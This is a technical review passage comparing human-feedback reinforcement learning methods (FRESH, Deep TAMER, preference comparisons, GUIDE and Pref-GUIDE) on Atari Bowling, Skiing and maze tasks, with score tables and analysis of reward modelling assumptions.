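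Synthetic labels would be less useful in Bowling. A program that judges clips by the score has to declare a tie whenever neither clip contains the end of a turn, while a person can see the pins fall before the points are awarded. Christiano and colleagues note that ties inform the reward model only if they aren't too common.

In FRESH, the trainer watches a recording and labels "fire" as bad on the screen where the bowler stands too low. This lowers the predicted probability that "fire" is the best action there and raises the combined probability of the other three. If enough of the heads predict "up", the agent earns a bonus of 0.2 for moving up in that position and none for firing. Because the label applies to exactly one action, FRESH avoids both the imprecise credit assignment of Deep TAMER and the long search of the comparison method.

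A trainer might wrongly believe that a low release is the right technique and that the three pins were bad luck. A contractor with this belief who compares results would still prefer the clip with eight pins, and a Deep TAMER trainer who rates by the number of pins would still disapprove of the three-pin throw. But a FRESH trainer who judges the action would label the low release good, and the agent would earn a bonus for repeating it. FRESH has the game's reward as a safeguard, but after clipping, a turn worth three points counts as much as one worth nine, so the reward can't correct for this belief.

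### Scores from different experiments

The three methods have no Atari game in common. Christiano and colleagues tested neither Bowling nor Skiing, and Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling. The only direct comparison of scores is therefore in Bowling, where Xiao and colleagues give an average of 187 for FRESH and about 180 for Deep TAMER.

Deep TAMER's agents learned for 15 minutes and never received the game's reward, while FRESH's agents played for much longer and did receive it. FRESH's seven-point lead is therefore weak evidence that labels are better than ratings. The lead may not be real, since Xiao and colleagues round FRESH's average to about 180 in their introduction.

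The choice of trainers may affect the scores as much as the choice of method. Deep TAMER's score is an average over nine people. Xiao and colleagues averaged five runs with different feedback, but they refer throughout to "a human operator" and don't report how many people gave labels. If one skilled trainer gave all the labels, the FRESH score may depend on that person's skill.

The human score also varies between papers. FRESH's reported lead of 21.4 per cent over human level is based on an expert average of about 154. Later papers use 160.7, which reduces the lead to 16 per cent.

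### Bowling and Skiing without a trainer

According to Xiao and colleagues, state-of-the-art deep reinforcement learning fails at Bowling and Skiing even after more than 100 million frames. They compared FRESH with Double DQN, IMPALA and Rainbow. Other agents have since done much better without any human feedback.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari test. It also lists scores for a variant of R2D2, an earlier agent that learns from many copies of a game at once, and for MuZero, a 2019 agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presented MEME, a more efficient successor to Agent57. In the table below, higher scores are better in both games.

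| Player | Bowling | Skiing |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 23 | −17,098 |
| Average human | 161 | −4,337 |
| FRESH, with human labels | 187 | −4,400 |
| MuZero | 260 | −29,968 |
| R2D2 variant | 162 | −3,851 |
| Agent57 after 1 billion frames | 34 | −25,261 |
| Agent57 after 90 billion frames | 240 | −4,289 |
| MEME after 200 million frames | 262 | −3,402 |
| MEME after 1 billion frames | 262 | −3,273 |

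The claim that such agents fail is therefore false in general. It was already out of date for Bowling when FRESH appeared in May 2020, because MuZero had reached a score of 260. It was more accurate for Skiing, where MuZero did far worse than random play, although Agent57 and the R2D2 variant slightly beat the human score in March 2020.

The claim held up for longer when the amount of play was limited. After a billion frames, ten times the figure that Xiao and colleagues mention, Agent57 was still barely better than random play in Bowling and worse than random in Skiing. MEME's results then disproved this version of the claim too. It comfortably beat FRESH in both games after 200 million frames, only about twice Xiao and colleagues' figure.

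Human feedback is still faster. At the console's 60 frames a second, 200 million frames take about 39 days of continuous play, and 90 billion take more than 47 years. Deep TAMER's agent reached roughly 180 points after 15 minutes of human training. In a simulated game, where many copies can run faster than real time, 39 days of play may be easier to obtain than a person's attention, but that usually isn't true for a physical robot.

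The way Agent57 learned Skiing also suggests that the main obstacle was late reward rather than a lack of human advice. The skier loses five seconds for every missed gate, but the agent receives its only reward at the end, in proportion to the total time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.00004 of its value, so a gate missed early on hardly matters. With a factor of 0.9999, the same reward counts for 0.90 of its value. Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999, and a selection program favours those that have recently scored well. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also tested a version of R2D2 with a higher discount factor, which averaged −4,596 in Skiing, close to the human score, and another that learned from longer stretches of play, which averaged −10,784.

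Agent57 also treats large rewards differently. Instead of clipping, it learns on a compressed scale:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\big) + 0.001x$$

On this scale, 1 point becomes 0.42, and the 24 points that follow a strike in the first section's example become 4.02. This gives the agent a reason to aim for strikes, whereas clipping would have reduced both rewards to 1. FRESH clipped its rewards, so the trainer had more to teach.

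These agents also use added rewards. Agent57 adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, with a weight between 0 and 0.3, in the same range as FRESH's weights of 0.2 and 0.1. But it estimates the long-term value of the bonus and of the game's reward in separate networks, and one of its 32 policies ignores the bonus. If the bonus makes the other policies play badly, the selection program can switch to that one. FRESH always adds its bonus at full strength. A program could handle a trainer's advice the way Agent57 handles its bonus, by training several policies that give the advice different weights and using the game's score to choose between them.

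The human scores in the table are averages for ordinary skilled play, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that these averages may underestimate what people can do. In Bowling, however, MEME's score is close to the maximum of 270 or 300, which leaves little room for a higher score. Kapturowski and colleagues also tested MEME on a version of the games that ignores some of the agent's actions at random. Its average after a billion frames fell to 213 in Bowling, with large differences between runs, but hardly changed in Skiing.

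### Comparisons and total order

Xiao and colleagues also criticised the comparison method on theoretical grounds. They wrote that it depends on "the existence of a (total) order" among trajectories, which are recorded stretches of play. In a total order, a trainer can rank any two stretches, and if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The reward model imposes such an order, apart from ties, because it assigns every clip a number. FRESH does too, because its agent adds up the game's reward and the two bonuses and prefers the game with the higher total. A DQN that learns only from the score does the same. The objection therefore applies to any agent that maximises a sum of rewards.

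Trainers don't have to supply a complete ranking. They only need to compare enough pairs to fit the reward model, which then ranks everything else. Christiano and colleagues let them skip pairs they couldn't compare.

Comparisons, however, can contradict each other in a way that good-or-bad labels can't. In Skiing, suppose clip A is the fastest, clip B passes the most gates, and clip C stays furthest from the trees. A trainer might prefer A to B for speed, B to C for gates, and C to A for safety. No set of total rewards for the clips can reproduce all three choices. The reward model fits them best by giving the clips equal totals, which predicts each choice with a probability of 0.5, so the three answers have the same effect as three ties.

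A FRESH trainer with the same shifting priorities would never produce such a circle, because FRESH doesn't use comparisons. The trainer might call a fast turn good in one recording and a similar turn bad in another because it missed a gate, but this inconsistency would be harder to recognise.

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes more than a consistent ranking, and this stronger assumption seems a better target for criticism. If the trainer prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, the formula requires a preference for A over C 88 per cent of the time. A trainer could rank the three clips consistently without matching these percentages, for instance because A and C differ in an obvious way while the other pairs are hard to tell apart. The program's estimate of how much better one clip is than another would then be wrong, which can matter when the agent has to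 choose between a small certain gain and a large uncertain one.

### Ratings by moving a mouse

It's also unclear which form of feedback people can give most accurately. Xiao and colleagues think it's easier to call an action good or bad than to give it a number. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. But they used a program in place of people to test the effect on learning, and so did MacGlashan and colleagues when they compared three kinds of feedback.

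In GUIDE, a 2024 system by Zhang and colleagues, trainers hover a mouse over a scale from −1 to 1 while the agent plays, so they can express degrees of approval without stopping to choose a key. Contrary to the view behind FRESH, Zhang and colleagues argue that a choice between good, neutral and bad loses information. Continuous rating also simplifies the timing, so the program assumes one fixed delay for all trainers instead of spreading each rating over several seconds.

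GUIDE adds the rating to the game's reward at every step and trains the agent on the sum:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{game}}$$

This makes it closer to FRESH than to Deep TAMER, since the agent looks ahead and uses both sources of reward. Unlike in FRESH, the bonus at first comes directly from the trainer, while a neural network learns to predict the ratings. The network provides the bonus once the trainer leaves.

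Each of the 50 participants received $20. Besides the simplified Bowling game described earlier, they trained agents in two mazes. In Find Treasure, the agent sees only the parts of the maze it has explored. It gains 10 points for finding the treasure and loses 1 point per step. In Hide-and-Seek, it must catch another agent that runs away, under the same scoring rules. These rules happen to protect GUIDE from the circling that Knox and Stone encountered. Even a trainer who gives the maximum rating of 1 at every step only cancels the step penalty, so the agent gains nothing by wandering and can still earn 10 points by finishing.

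With 10 minutes of human feedback, GUIDE raised the success rate by up to 30 per cent over an agent that learned from the game's reward alone. This was presumably in one of the mazes, because Bowling has a score instead of a success rate. The result shows that ratings from untrained people can help. Zhang and colleagues also compared GUIDE with a modified Deep TAMER, whose trainers gave separate positive and negative ratings. That comparison doesn't show whether a sliding scale is better than two keys, because the Deep TAMER agent also ignored the game's reward and looked only one step ahead.

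Before the training sessions, participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction time, mental rotation and predicting how a ball would move. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reports that people with stronger skills in some of these areas trained much better agents. Such differences are a problem when comparing methods that each had a handful of trainers.

### Ratings turned into comparisons

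Pref-GUIDE provides a more controlled test of ratings against comparisons. Ji and Chen reused the ratings from GUIDE's 50 participants and changed only how the program learns from them after the trainer has left. GUIDE trains a network to predict each rating as a number, while Pref-GUIDE converts the ratings into comparisons and fits a reward model to those. Both use the same ratings, so differences between trainers can't explain the results.

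The conversion works as follows:

1. The program takes 10 consecutive ratings, which cover 5 seconds of play. Each rating belongs to a very short clip of three screens and the agent's actions.
2. It forms all 45 possible pairs of clips and labels the one with the higher rating as better.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, it labels the pair as a tie.
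4. It moves on to the next 10 ratings, and finally fits a reward model to all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

The short window is meant to handle trainers who become stricter over time. Suppose a trainer rates exploration 0.6 early on, when the agent plays badly, but later gives −0.1 for exploring and 0.4 for heading straight to the treasure. If most of the exploration happened early, GUIDE's network may predict a higher rating for exploring than for going to the treasure. Pref-GUIDE never compares an early rating with a late one. In a late window that contains both behaviours, going to the treasure has the higher rating, so it is preferred. More generally, adding a constant to every rating in a window changes no comparisons, unless a rating reaches the end of the scale.

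To show that raters' standards change, Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to place similar clips close together on a map, and coloured each clip by its rating. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings in the two mazes, though this was less clear in Bowling. But the map doesn't show when each rating was given, so careless ratings or a wrong estimate of the delay would produce a similar map. Two similar views of a maze can also deserve different ratings if the agent is exploring in one and lost in the other. MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment is better evidence because everyone in it rated the same step.

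The conversion also produces a lot of training data. At two ratings a second, a 10-minute session gives 1,200 ratings, which yield more than 10,700 different pairs if the window moves forward one rating at a time. But the extra pairs contain no new judgements. Each rating appears in up to 18 pairs, so one slip of the mouse can produce 18 comparisons that are all wrong in the same direction. The formula also lacks the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used. The window doesn't correct a wrong delay either. If a trainer reacts a second more slowly than the assumed delay, every rating lands two clips too late, and the program may rank the wrong one of two neighbouring moments higher.

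This may be why the conversion alone didn't help everybody. Learning from one person's converted ratings beat GUIDE's method when that person gave high-quality feedback. To make use of the less reliable trainers, Ji and Chen fitted a separate reward model for each participant, used all the models to compare the same pairs of clips, and trained a final reward model on the combined votes. This version was reliable across participants and clearly beat the methods that predict ratings as numbers.

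However, the vote also increases the amount of feedback. An agent trained with it uses ratings from 50 people, more than eight hours of human attention in each maze, while an agent trained on one person's ratings uses 10 minutes. The fairest evidence that comparisons work better than numerical ratings therefore comes from the version without a vote, where their advantage depended on good feedback. No participant compared two clips, so neither version tests whether people make fewer mistakes when comparing than when rating.

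In the more complex tasks, agents trained with the vote even did better than agents trained with a reward written by experts. That reward encouraged exploration while the target was out of sight and moving closer once it was visible. Zhang and colleagues had described it as an upper limit for GUIDE because it had no noise or delay. But a reward without noise can still favor the wrong actions. In a maze, for example, moving closer to the target may lead the agent into a dead end, and a person who can see the walls would disapprove.
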